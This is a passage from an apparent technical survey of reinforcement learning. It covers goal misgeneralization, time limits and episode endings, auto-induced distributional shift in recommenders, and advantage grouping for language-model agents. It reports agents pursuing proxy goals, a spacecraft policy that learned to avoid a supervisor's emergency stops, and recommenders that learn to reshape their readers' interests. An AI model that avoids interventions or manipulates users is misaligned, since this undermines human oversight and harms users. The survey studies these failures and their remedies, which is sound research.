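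An adversary that chose levels only for their low returns would be less useful, because it would also pick levels like the one in the third row. When the researchers tried this, typically about 80% of the levels in the adversary's collection were impossible, compared with about 18% of ordinary corner levels. The resulting agents performed poorly even in normal mazes.

### Where minimax regret worked and failed

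The researchers compared ordinary random sampling with two approximations of minimax regret. Both keep a collection of levels with high estimated regret and train the agent on them repeatedly. The more advanced one, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of these levels. In the main experiments, the alterations could produce new distinguishing levels only from existing ones.

In the corner maze, every version of the regret method produced agents that went for the cheese when just 1% of levels were distinguishing levels. Random sampling needed about 10%. The advantage was smaller in the maze with the dish, where random sampling already worked at about 1%. Longer training helped random sampling in that maze at 0.1%, but at lower shares even 1.5 billion steps gave worse results than most of the regret methods achieved in 200 million.

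Calculating regret requires the best possible return, which is usually unknown, so the practical version of the method used the highest return the agent had ever earned in a level. In the keys-and-chests game, this figure can be far too low, because an agent rarely does well by chance in levels with ten keys and only three chests. The estimated regret is then too small, and the adversary neglects the levels that the agent most needs. With these estimates, ACCEL did worse than random sampling. When a separate program calculated the best possible return exactly, ACCEL worked in all three games, even when only 0.001% of levels were distinguishing.

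The other versions failed once such levels became too rare. When there were none, the only version that solved the problem was a variant of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese independently of the training levels. Some agents also still failed when the cheese was in particular positions. The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can generate and for which the reward is correct, so it doesn't help if the designer never allowed for cheese outside the corner and the adversary can't put it there.

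### Wrong goal or wrong feature?

All of these failures can also be described more simply as the network relying on the wrong feature. Image classifiers do this too. Shah and colleagues cite one that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, because every wolf in its training pictures stood in snow. The keys-and-chests agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach keys it already had, which were shown in its inventory display. That looks more like a response to pictures of keys than a desire to own keys.

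Describing a failure as a wrong goal implies that the agent still acts competently over many steps. Shah and colleagues tested an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following a partner. When the partner went in a wrong order, the agent kept following it and collected repeated penalties, although its input included the rewards it had received. Acting at random would have earned about zero. When the researchers turned the agent's picture upside down instead, it got stuck. Both failures involved unfamiliar input, but the agent used its navigation skill harmfully only in the first.

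Langosco and colleagues try to make this difference precise. They compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what an agent did in a run. In the first, an agent is pursuing some reward function R. In the second, a "device" d follows a fixed rule that has not been optimised for any goal. The probability of the trajectory under each explanation is an average over all the candidates, weighted by how plausible each one was beforehand:

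p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

By their definition, a policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new environment and p_agent is larger than p_device on average.

One test of the definition used a 20-by-20 grid, where each candidate goal was to reach a particular square. For runs that went straight to the goal's old location, the negative logarithm of the probability was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation. Lower numbers mean higher probability, so these runs correctly counted as goal-directed. For runs that mostly wandered at random, the figures were 72 for the agent explanation and 69 for the device explanation, and the probability of the agent explanation was only 7%.

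The test is limited because the researchers constructed the runs themselves instead of taking them from trained networks. Its result also depends on which goals and rules count as candidates. The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to choose sensible prior weights for goals and that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments. In CoinRun, they had to identify the proxy from behaviour, using tests such as the permeable wall.

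An agent can also get low reward because it lacks a skill. If it passes a coin because it can't climb up to it, it may not have the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues therefore require that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new environment, meaning that it could learn the task with a little extra training. They describe this notion of capability as provisional. Their definition doesn't require the network to contain a goal in any form, and it allows several goals to fit the same behaviour.

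A single goal may be the wrong description of what an agent has learned. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a mouse controlled by a neural network, which had trained with the cheese within five squares of the top right corner in each direction. In about 5,000 new mazes where the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese about 71% of the time. Three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the corner, predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The mouse's choice therefore depended partly on the layout of the maze.

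Mini and colleagues also found 11 internal channels in the network that responded to the cheese's position. When they replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Changing just one of 32,768 internal values often sent the mouse towards a different part of the maze. The network may therefore represent the cheese's location even when the mouse runs past it.

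Brown and Young's results support using the word "goal" for these agents only in a modest sense, to mean largely a weighted list of features. They calculated a score for each object for each agent, then used the scores to predict the agent's choices in pairs they had left out of the calculation. The predictions were correct in 89.7% of cases, excluding near-ties, so the agents' preferences were fairly consistent even though they had never had to choose between those objects in training. But most of this consistency can come from features. Scoring each object by adding a value for its colour to a value for its shape achieved 88% of the improvement over random guessing that came from giving every object its own score.

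## Where an episode ends: time limits and effects that outlast an episode

An episode of CoinRun ends when the agent reaches the coin, which is part of the game. In many other tasks, an episode ends only because the program resets the simulation after a fixed number of steps. A simulated robot that is walking well when it is reset at step 1,000 could have kept walking. If the learning algorithm treats that time-out like a fall, it makes a merging error, because the robot could have earned much more reward had the episode continued, whereas it can earn none after a fall.

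### A reset that looks like an ending

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, these rewards are worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The designers reset the simulation every five steps to collect varied data, and their code records each reset as an ending, which has a value of zero because nothing follows it.

The agent has no clock, so all five steps look the same to it and share a single value V. If it sees each step equally often, four updates in five bootstrap from V, and the fifth uses the reward alone:

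V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × V

V = 1 / (1 − 0.72) ≈ 3.6

When the agent can stop in exchange for a single reward of 5, it does so and gives up a stream of rewards worth 10. As with other merging errors, more training doesn't help.

Longer episodes reduce the error. With a limit of nine steps the estimate is exactly 5, and with 100 steps it is 9.2. But an agent that looks further ahead needs a longer limit. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 1,000 steps, a common combination for simulated robots, the estimate is 91 instead of 100. The direction of the error depends on the sign of the rewards. If every step gives a reward of −1, the five-step estimate is −3.6 instead of −10, so the agent underestimates how bad it is to carry on.

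Taking the payment of 5 is a mistake only if the task continues after five steps. If the task ends there, the remaining rewards are worth at most 4.1, so taking the payment is better.

| Steps left | Value if the deadline is real | Estimate without a clock | Value if the task continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 10 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 10 |

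The agent's estimate is wrong in both cases. With a real deadline, it should refuse a payment of 3 while four or five steps remain and accept it after that, but without a clock it always refuses.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as aliasing between states that differ only in the time left. The chance that a visit to a state ends the episode then seems to depend on the agent's behaviour. If the agent spends a whole episode of T steps in its starting state, one visit in T ends the episode, but if it leaves at once and never returns, none do. The paper proposes one remedy for real deadlines and another for limits that exist only in training.

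### When the deadline is real

If the task has a real deadline, Pardo and colleagues add the remaining time to the agent's input. The agent learns a separate value for each combination of state and time left, and bootstraps from the value of the next state with one step fewer to go. They credit Harada with showing in 1997 that including the remaining time is important, but found that later researchers had largely overlooked it.

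In the simplest example, an agent can wait in a safe state for no reward or jump into a trap. The jump gives a reward of 1, but every later step in the trap gives -1. In a ten-step episode, the best plan is to wait nine steps and jump on the last. An agent with a clock can learn this plan, while one without a clock does best never to jump.

Another example is a grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite corner. Each move gives a reward of -1, staying put gives 0, and the episode ends after three steps. The agent starts in a random cell. If it can't observe the time remaining, Q-learning gives a cell next to the better goal a value of 49, and cells two, three and four moves away values of about 31, 20 and 12. An agent four moves away can't reach the goal in three steps, so it should stay put, and the true value of its cell is zero. Instead, it makes three moves towards the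 goal and ends with a total reward of -3.

The agent can follow the best policy here without a clock, using only its position. If a goal is within three moves, it heads there, and otherwise it stays where it is. As in McCallum's maze, however, a bootstrapping learner doesn't find that policy. Learning from full returns avoids the problem in the grid, because a trip that falls short has a return of −3, but it doesn't help with the trap, where the right action depends on the time.

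A clock also lets an agent adjust its risks to the time left. In a third task, a car is stuck in a queue nine places from its exit. Staying in the queue moves it forward half the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but causes a crash 10% of the time. With unlimited time, a driver who stays in the queue always reaches the exit, while one who always overtakes reaches it in about 35% of attempts. With one place to go and one step left, overtaking is better. The agent with a clock learned to switch between waiting and overtaking, but the agent without one could only learn a fixed choice for each position.

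Pardo and colleagues then trained PPO, a standard algorithm for neural network policies, on 19 simulated control tasks. Adding the remaining time to the agent's input improved results on many of them, especially without discounting, where ordinary PPO often became unstable. On some tasks the two versions did equally well at first, but ordinary PPO later stopped improving. Early in training, the agent usually falls before the time limit, so the limit causes trouble only once the agent is skilled enough to reach it.

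Because of the clock, a one-legged robot called Hopper learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, to gain extra distance. That is the right move if the task ends there, but it would make a robot that has to keep going fall over.

### When the limit exists only in training

For a task that continues, the remedy is to bootstrap past the cut. The update uses the reward alone only when the task itself has ended:

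target = r, after a real ending

target = r + γV(s′), after any other step, including a time-out

In the example with a reward of 1 per step, every update now bootstraps, so V = 1 + 0.9V and the estimate is 10. In the grid, the agent learned to go for the reward of 50 from every cell, although no training episode lasted more than three steps. This worked because episodes started in random cells. An agent that moves three steps toward the goal from the far corner can use the value of the cell it has reached, which it learned in episodes that started closer to the goal.

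The Hopper robot trained this way on episodes of only 200 steps could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. Pardo and colleagues also tested a ball that pushes a cube to a series of targets. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target. In tests of 1,000 steps, the agent that bootstrapped past the time limit reached far more targets than the agent trained with ordinary PPO.

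Time-outs cause a further problem for agents that learn from stored experience. Where an agent runs out of time depends on how it behaved, so old records include time-outs in places where the current policy would never time out. In a grid task with a limit of 200 steps, a larger store of experience severely slowed ordinary Q-learning. When the agent bootstrapped past the time limit, it learned much faster, and the size of the store made almost no difference.

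Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, tested the remedy with a different learning algorithm and ran each experiment ten times. The remedy improved results significantly, especially for two simulated robots that often reached the time limit. They also noted that researchers often don't report whether they use it, which makes published results harder to compare.

The remedy depends on a good estimate of the value of the state where the episode is cut off. If every episode starts in the same place and stops before the agent gets far, the agent has no experience of the states that come later. Pardo and colleagues recommend random starting states for this reason.

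*Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the alternative of running the simulation past the nominal limit until the missing rewards hardly matter. If rewards never exceed 1, those more than n steps beyond the limit are together worth at most γⁿ/(1 − γ). Bringing this below 1% of the highest possible value takes 44 extra steps when γ is 0.9 and 459 when γ is 0.99. This avoids relying on an estimate at the cut, but the number of extra steps rises quickly for agents that look far ahead.

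### Crashes and emergency stops

Some interruptions, such as a crash the agent can recover from, are neither real endings nor simple time-outs. In *ReBound*, Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) trained small racing cars that back away from the wall after a crash and continue driving. The reward function already penalizes crashing. If the algorithm records the crash as an ending, the agent also loses the value of all later driving, which Honda and colleagues call a hidden collision penalty. This extra penalty grows as the car recovers faster, because there is more value to lose.

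Treating the crash as an ordinary time-out has the opposite fault. The algorithm bootstraps from the state after recovery as if it came one step later, so it doesn't penalize the lost time. Honda and colleagues instead discount that state's value by the actual recovery time. On one track, recovery took 38 steps on average, so with γ = 0.99 the state after recovery counts at about 68% of its value.

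The experiments compared these treatments on three simulated tracks. The final version also subtracts a running average from the rewards, a technique called reward centring that stabilises learning. The scores are average returns in tests that ended at the first crash.

| Treatment of a crash | Weight of the state after recovery | LabTrack-Sim | MoscowRaceway | Oschersleben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
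| Ending | 0 | 52.9 | 136.3 | 161.9 |
| Time-out | 0.99 | 11.1 | 84.5 | 52.7 |
| Actual recovery time | about 0.68 | 47.4 | 130.6 | 83.9 |
| Actual recovery time and reward centring | about 0.68 | 139.7 | 234.8 | 220.7 |

The agents trained with time-outs drove too aggressively and crashed in every test. Counting the recovery time helped on all three tracks, but without reward centring it did no better than treating the crash as an ending. Combining the two worked much better. Reward centring did not bring that improvement when crashes counted as endings, so both parts seem necessary. On a real car, the full method reached an average speed of 2.0 metres per second, compared with 1.4 when crashes counted as endings, though the researchers trained each version only once.

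The end of an episode can change behaviour even if no reward is attached to it. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, improved an existing policy for landing a simulated spacecraft, using a supervisor who could press an emergency stop. In one test, they set the reward for being stopped to zero but recorded each stop as a real end of the episode. With no reward at stake, training should have left the policy as it was. Instead, the policy learned to avoid stops, and its rate of successful landings collapsed.

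This happens because ending an episode early cuts off all the reward the agent could still gain. Pronovost and colleagues therefore record emergency stops as interruptions and bootstrap from the next state, so that a stop carries only the penalty the designer chose.

A designer may also want an ending to work as a penalty. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* by Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) treats each breach of a limit, such as too much force on a joint, as a partial ending. The method multiplies both the current reward and the discount factor by a number α between 0 and 1, which is smaller for worse breaches. With α = 0.8 at every step, the stream of rewards worth 10 would fall to 0.8/(1 − 0.72), or about 2.9. On a simulated human body with 90 muscles, the method produced its most realistic walking after 21 million steps, compared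 with 90 million for an established method.

### How software marks the two kinds of ending

Researchers usually call a real ending a *termination* and an outside interruption a *truncation*. For years, much of the software they used made it easy to confuse the two. After every step, Gym, a widely used library that connects agents to simulated tasks, returned a signal called "done" that showed only whether the simulation needed a reset. The reason was in a separate field that many programmers didn't know about.

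The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that only one of the top four search results for a tutorial on a popular algorithm in July 2022 handled the difference between termination and truncation correctly. Version 0.26 of Gym replaced the "done" signal with two signals, "terminated" and "truncated", and Gym's successor, Gymnasium, kept them. The developers considered solutions that would have let old programs keep running, but rejected them because programmers would then have had no reason to notice and correct the error.

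The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* gives the correction in one line. Both signals are 1 if true and 0 if false.

Incorrect: target = r + γ × (1 − done) × V(s′)

Correct: target = r + γ × (1 − terminated) × V(s′)

A time limit counts as a termination if it is part of the task, and the agent's input then needs to include the time left. It counts as a truncation if the designer added it to collect varied data. The same five-step limit could be either, so the designer has to decide which it is, and the software can only record that decision.

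*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the difference between termination and truncation the "most consequential implementation detail" in reinforcement learning. *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast learning routines, also distinguishes a third boundary, the end of one of the fixed-length blocks in which programs often store experience. A block can run out in the middle of an episode. The learner should bootstrap there too, but no reset has taken place. After a truncation, the next entry in the block may be the start of a new episode, so the learner has to bootstrap from the state at the cut and not count the new episode's rewards toward the old one.

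### A learner that invests in later episodes

Outside a simulator, a reset may not separate one episode from the next. A news recommender might treat each visit as a separate episode, but the same readers return the next day, and the articles it showed them may have changed what they click on. The recommender can then improve its accuracy by making readers easier to predict, as well as by getting better at predicting them.

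Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when learners start to use the second route. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own behaviour. An incentive to cause such a change is *hidden* if the learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist. Training a recommender only on the accuracy of its current prediction might hide the incentive, because changing the readers would improve only later predictions.

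They built two small tests. In the first, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. This adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but reduces the error later. A learner that minimizes only the present round's error should not do it.

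The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that the agent plays against its own past self. The agent's reward depends on its current action and its action in the previous round.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the present round but reduces the reward in the next round by 1. An agent that always defects therefore earns −0.5 a round, while one that always cooperates earns 0. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, which should make the agent ignore the next round and defect. Cooperating counts as failure in this test because it means the agent is sacrificing present reward to influence its own future.

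Simple learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, a common way of tuning learning algorithms. It trains many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still optimized only for reward in the present round, and the rewards did not change. But with large populations, the learners often failed the tests.

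One reason is that the outer selection process works on a longer timescale. A learner that has been cooperating has earned more reward by the time the process compares scores, so more copies of it survive. The same thing happened when the researchers replaced the selection process with one that adjusted the learner to maximise its total reward over several rounds.

Selection can also favour cooperation when it compares learners after every round. Suppose all the learners cooperate and then one starts to defect. It earns 0.5 at first, and selection copies it. In the next round it earns −0.5, less than the cooperators. Learners that cooperate now have usually cooperated before, which gives them a better starting point.

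Q-learning sometimes failed without any outer process. Its discount factor was zero and it couldn't observe its previous action, so it averaged the rewards for defecting after cooperation with those for defecting after defection. While the agent cooperates, an occasional defection earns 0.5 and looks attractive. Once it switches to defecting, each defection earns −0.5 and soon looks bad again. The estimates for cooperating and defecting can therefore stay close together, and in 10 of 30 runs the agent went on cooperating most of the time. As in row M of the three-state problem, the agent's behaviour changed the mix of rewards that its estimates averaged. This happened only with a particular starting point; without it, Q-learning always learned to defect.

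### Rotating learners through copies of a task

The proposed remedy is *context swapping*, which runs as many copies of the task as there are learners and moves every learner to the next copy after each round. A learner's cooperation then improves the next round for the learner that takes its place, so selection no longer favours a learner for its own past cooperation.

Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of the simple learners, and Q-learning passed every time with it. It worked less well for small populations with frequent selection. With ten learners and a comparison after every round, up to 20% of actions were still cooperative.

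Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. The recommender predicts which article a reader will click on and puts one at the top of the page. Seeing an article increases the reader's interest in that type, and readers who like what they see are more likely to return. The simulation therefore has some change built in, and they tested whether population-based training would increase it.

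With 20 recommenders, population-based training improved accuracy faster, but the readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. Better predictions alone might explain this, so the researchers also compared recommenders with equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained with population-based training still changed the readers more than those trained without it. Below 60%, they changed the readers less, perhaps because weaker recommenders could not exploit the effect.

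In this experiment, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the changes, and it made learning harder for recommenders trained without selection. Context swapping assumes that the copies of the site remain the same situation, but they started with the same readers and grew apart as each recommender influenced its readers. A recommender that moved to another copy therefore faced readers with different interests, for whom its predictions might be wrong.

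The researchers call the simulation an extremely crude model of reality, so it doesn't show how much any real news site changes its readers. It does show that replacing the training procedure can change how a learner succeeds, even when success is measured the same way. Removing an incentive to change readers is also different from rewarding the system for keeping them as they are. Readers might change their minds for good reasons, and the researchers did not want to prevent that.

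### Rewarding success over several attempts

Sometimes a designer wants the agent to use one episode to do better in later ones. A language model that gets three attempts at a puzzle might do best to use the first to find out how the puzzle works. Ordinary training rewards each attempt separately, so a failed attempt gets the same reward whether or not it revealed anything useful.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained a language-model agent on the combined reward from up to three attempts at the same task. Their method, LaMer, uses *meta-reinforcement learning*, which trains an agent on many tasks so that it learns how to adapt to a new one. The attempts end once one succeeds. If an attempt fails, the agent writes a short reflection on what went wrong and starts the task again with its reflections and a record of earlier attempts.

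The return for an action in attempt n is

Gₙ = gₙ + δgₙ₊₁ + δ²gₙ₊₂ + …

where gₙ is the return within the attempt from that action on, the later terms are the returns of whole later attempts, and δ is a second discount factor that applies between attempts. By default δ was 0.6. If the agent fails twice and then earns 1, the actions in its first attempt get a return of 0.36 and those in its second get 0.6.

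Suppose an agent can either guess, which succeeds 50% of the time, or investigate, which succeeds only 40% of the time at first but raises the chance to 90% on later attempts. Guessing is better if only the first attempt counts. If the agent has up to three attempts, and each failure multiplies the reward for eventual success by δ = 0.6, the expected return is about 0.70 for guessing and 0.74 for investigating, so training favours investigating.

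Jiang and colleagues compared LaMer with several forms of ordinary reinforcement learning, using Qwen3-4B, a fairly small language model. The strongest of these was GiGPO, which LaMer also uses to adjust the model. LaMer and GiGPO trained on the same number of attempts. The tasks were Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), Minesweeper, and a simulated online shop.

| Task and method | Success within one attempt | Within two | Within three |
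|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, GiGPO | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| Sokoban, LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper, GiGPO | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| Minesweeper, LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| Online shop, GiGPO | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| Online shop, LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

In Minesweeper and the shop, LaMer lowered the success rate on the first attempt but raised it by much more by the third. Both tasks hide information that the agent can discover by acting. In Sokoban, where the whole board is visible, LaMer did not lower first-attempt success. This fits the idea that the agent learned to explore, and its attempts were also more varied than those of the ordinary agents. But LaMer also trains the agent to write and use reflections, so some of the gain may come from learning better from mistakes, whether or not they came from exploring.

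The best value of δ was around 0.6 for Sokoban and the shop, while Minesweeper did better with 0.9. Higher values give the agent more reason to gather information but less reason to succeed early. In two of these three tasks, ordinary training would work better for a user who allows only one attempt.

LaMer's advantage extended to new tasks. In a text-based household simulation, Jiang and colleagues trained agents on four kinds of chore and tested them on two others. LaMer raised success from 58.1% to 81.0% at cooling an object and putting it away, and from 36.0% to 50.2% at placing two objects. Training with LaMer took about twice as long as ordinary training, because the agent had to finish each attempt before starting the next.

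### Exploration without credit for later episodes

LaMer relies on rewards from later attempts to teach the agent to explore. A simple example shows why they might. Suppose one slot machine always pays 0.6, and an untried machine always pays some fixed amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. The new machine pays 0.1 less on average than the known one. But it has a 40% chance of being better, and when it is, it pays 0.2 more on average, so knowing what it pays is worth 0.08 in each later round. An agent that counts later rewards should therefore try the new machine if at least two more rounds will follow, while an agent that counts only the current round's reward should stay with the known one.

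Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested this reasoning with agents that received no bonus for exploring. They expected exploration to require three conditions: tasks repeat, the agent remembers earlier episodes, and its actions get credit for rewards in later episodes. They adapted a language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to estimate the value of each action from a record of past actions and rewards. One task was a *bandit*, a choice between three slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. The other was a small grid where the agent had to find a goal and avoid holes. The researchers kept the same machines or grid for multiple episodes before replacing them.

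The agent scored 0.70 in the bandit task when each set of machines lasted 30 episodes on average, on a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect knowledge scores 1. Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method, scored 0.61. When the machines changed after every episode, the agent scored 0.04, which is indistinguishable from chance. Shortening its memory from 1,024 to 32 tokens, the units in which the model reads its record, also reduced the score to about zero. The first two conditions were therefore necessary in this task.

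The third was not. With the discount factor between episodes set to zero, the agent learned only from the reward in the current episode. In the bandit task, it still explored and did about as well as before. In the grid, its score fell from 0.67 to 0.41, which is still well above chance.

Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the agent was unintentionally imitating Thompson sampling. That method keeps a range of plausible payout rates for each machine, draws one rate at random from each range and picks the machine with the highest draw. Machines the agent knows little about have wide ranges, so they sometimes get picked. A language model's estimates can vary with small details of its record, and this variation might act like random draws. The researchers think the imitation becomes less accurate in the grid, where the agent has to estimate the result of a long series of moves.

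As evidence, Rentschler and Roberts report that the agent's choices varied a lot at first and became more consistent with experience. But a purely greedy agent could show the same pattern, because different machines will look best in different runs after a few random results, and the estimates become more alike across runs as results accumulate. The researchers acknowledge that the explanation remains a hypothesis.

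Given the bandit result and the prisoner's dilemma tests, it is risky to infer an agent's behaviour from its discount factor alone. In both studies, agents with a discount factor of zero sometimes acted in ways that brought rewards only later. The cause was selection among learners or a hidden previous action in the dilemma, and possibly variation in the model's estimates in the bandit task.

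## Grouping matching steps when training language-model agents

LaMer trains its language model with GiGPO, which compares what an agent did in the same situation on different runs of a task. Standard GiGPO treats two situations as the same if the agent saw exactly the same text. This rule helps separate good steps from bad ones, but it can merge situations with different histories, and it leaves some steps with no matching steps to compare with.

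### Comparing whole runs

GiGPO builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way to train language models by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts the same task several times from the same starting point, usually eight. Each run i then gets an *advantage*, a measure of how much better it did than the group:

A_run = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's returns) / (standard deviation of the group's returns)

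Training makes the actions in a run more likely if the run's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of eight runs succeed with a return of 1 and the others return 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each return and dividing by the standard deviation gives each successful run an advantage of 1.73 and each failed run an advantage of −0.58. The group's average replaces a critic, so there is no second network to train.

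The drawback is that every step in a run gets the same advantage. An agent that opens ten wrong drawers before it finds a mug becomes more likely to open all ten again.

### Comparing steps taken from the same page

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, added a comparison between single steps. They collect all the steps in the eight runs where the agent faced the same page or screen, and compare the returns that followed. Such repeats are common because the runs start in the same place and untrained agents often go round in circles. The two formulas are

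A_step = (Rₜ − mean of the step group's returns) / F

A = A_run + ω A_step

where Rₜ is the discounted return from step t on, with γ = 0.95, and F is either the standard deviation of the step group's returns or simply 1. The weight ω was 1 in all their experiments.

Suppose one run reaches a page of search results and clicks the wrong item. It goes back, clicks the right item and buys it, for a reward of 1. Another run reaches the same page, clicks "next page" and never finds the item. The three steps taken from the results page form a group, with returns of 0.95 for clicking the right item, 0.86 for the wrong one and 0 for "next page". With F = 1, their advantages are about 0.35, 0.25 and −0.60. The order is correct, but the wrong click still gets a positive advantage because the agent recovered from it.

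Feng and colleagues trained two small language models, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on two simulated environments. ALFWorld is a set of text-based household chores, and WebShop is an online shop with 1.1 million products. The table gives success rates averaged over three random seeds.

| Environment and model | GRPO | GiGPO, F = standard deviation | GiGPO, F = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
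| ALFWorld, 1.5B | 72.8% | 86.7% | 86.1% |
| ALFWorld, 7B | 77.6% | 90.8% | 90.2% |
| WebShop, 1.5B | 56.8% | 65.0% | 67.4% |
| WebShop, 7B | 66.1% | 72.8% | 75.2% |

Removing either of the two comparisons clearly reduced success with the smaller model. The step comparison reuses runs that GRPO requires anyway, so it added only about half a second to a six-minute training round.

Steps can also be grouped by rules other than exact matching. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) describes GiGPO as requiring a "state identifier", a function that determines whether two steps began in equivalent states.

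### The same page after different histories

Some of GiGPO's developers later identified a flaw in the rule. In *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, He, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent can reach the same page by different routes. For example, Feng and colleagues printed a sample run in which the text of a product page is almost the same before and after the agent chooses a colour and size, but clicking "buy now" is correct only after the choice.

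Suppose a shop's page shows that the basket contains one item, but not which one. With the right item in the basket, checking out returns 1 and searching further returns 0.8, because the agent wastes time before it buys. With the wrong item, checking out returns 0 and searching further returns 0.6. If all four cases are equally common, the average return from this page is 0.6 overall, 0.9 for runs with the right item, and 0.3 for runs with the wrong one.

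| Item in basket | Action | Return | Compared with everyone on the page | Compared with the same history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Check out | 1 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Right | Search | 0.8 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Wrong | Check out | 0 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Wrong | Search | 0.6 | 0 | +0.3 |

The pooled comparison gives a positive advantage to searching when the right item is in the basket, although checking out is better. When the wrong item is in the basket, searching is the best choice, but the comparison gives it no advantage.

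He and colleagues tracked steps that shared both the current page and the whole history in the agent's prompt. The advantages GiGPO computed differed noticeably from those computed within these stricter groups, and GRPO's differed more. The researchers also tried training with only the strict groups, but few steps had such a match, the groups were small, and training failed.

### Nested groups

Their method, HGPO, uses loose and strict groups together. It compares each step with all steps on the same page, then with those that also share the previous page, then the previous two, and so on up to K pages. The final advantage is a weighted average:

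A = w₀A₀ + w₁A₁ + … + w_K A_K

w_k = (k + 1)^α / (1^α + 2^α + … + (K + 1)^α)

Here A_k is the advantage computed among steps that share the current page and the k pages before it. With K = 2 and α = 1, the weights on A_0, A_1 and A_2 are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, so longer matches get more weight.

In the basket example, suppose the previous page shows which item the agent added. The two stricter comparisons then use the average for the agent's own history. If we leave out the division by the standard deviation, searching with the right item gets 0.2/6 − 0.1 × 5/6 = −0.05, which now has the correct sign. Searching with the wrong item gets 0.25, up from 0. But if no other run shares the agent's history, the stricter groups contribute nothing, and only the misleading pooled comparison is left.

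He and colleagues compared GiGPO and HGPO with two or four earlier steps in the agent's prompt. The table gives average success rates.

| Model and steps of history | Method | ALFWorld, familiar tasks | ALFWorld, unfamiliar tasks | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, two | GiGPO | 90.2% | 84.8% | 66.5% |
| 1.5B, two | HGPO | 92.8% | 90.2% | 71.5% |
| 1.5B, four | GiGPO | 93.3% | 91.5% | 73.2% |
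| 1.5B, four | HGPO | 94.9% | 92.1% | 78.1% |
| 7B, two | GiGPO | 93.3% | 92.2% | 77.6% |
| 7B, two | HGPO | 95.4% | 92.1% | 78.5% |
| 7B, four | GiGPO | 95.6% | 95.2% | 77.8% |
| 7B, four | HGPO | 96.0% | 94.9% | 79.3% |

HGPO improved the smaller model's results on every measure, but made little difference to the larger one and slightly lowered its success on unfamiliar tasks. The researchers suggest that the smaller model takes longer, more repetitive routes, which makes mismatched histories more common. Showing the agent more history was at least as useful as changing the groups. With the smaller model, GiGPO with four steps of history outperformed HGPO with two steps on all three measures.

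The ablations, all with the smaller model, give mixed support for the nested groups. Going back to a single group per page lowered success on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks from 90.2% to 85.1% with two steps of history. On WebShop it raised success from 71.5% to 73.2%, a difference well within the variation between seeds. Equal weights (α = 0) did about as well as the default or better with two steps of history, but worse with four. Setting α to 2 usually gave worse results than α = 1, probably because it gives too much weight to very small groups.

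An outside comparison is less favourable to HGPO. Fan and Liu (2026), in *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, retrained the 1.5B model with both HGPO and GiGPO. HGPO did better on ALFWorld (87.8% against 85.5%) but worse on WebShop (65.6% against 67.6%). With a 3B model on ALFWorld, HGPO reached 89.1% and GiGPO 93.0%.

### Does the pooled average mislead the agent?

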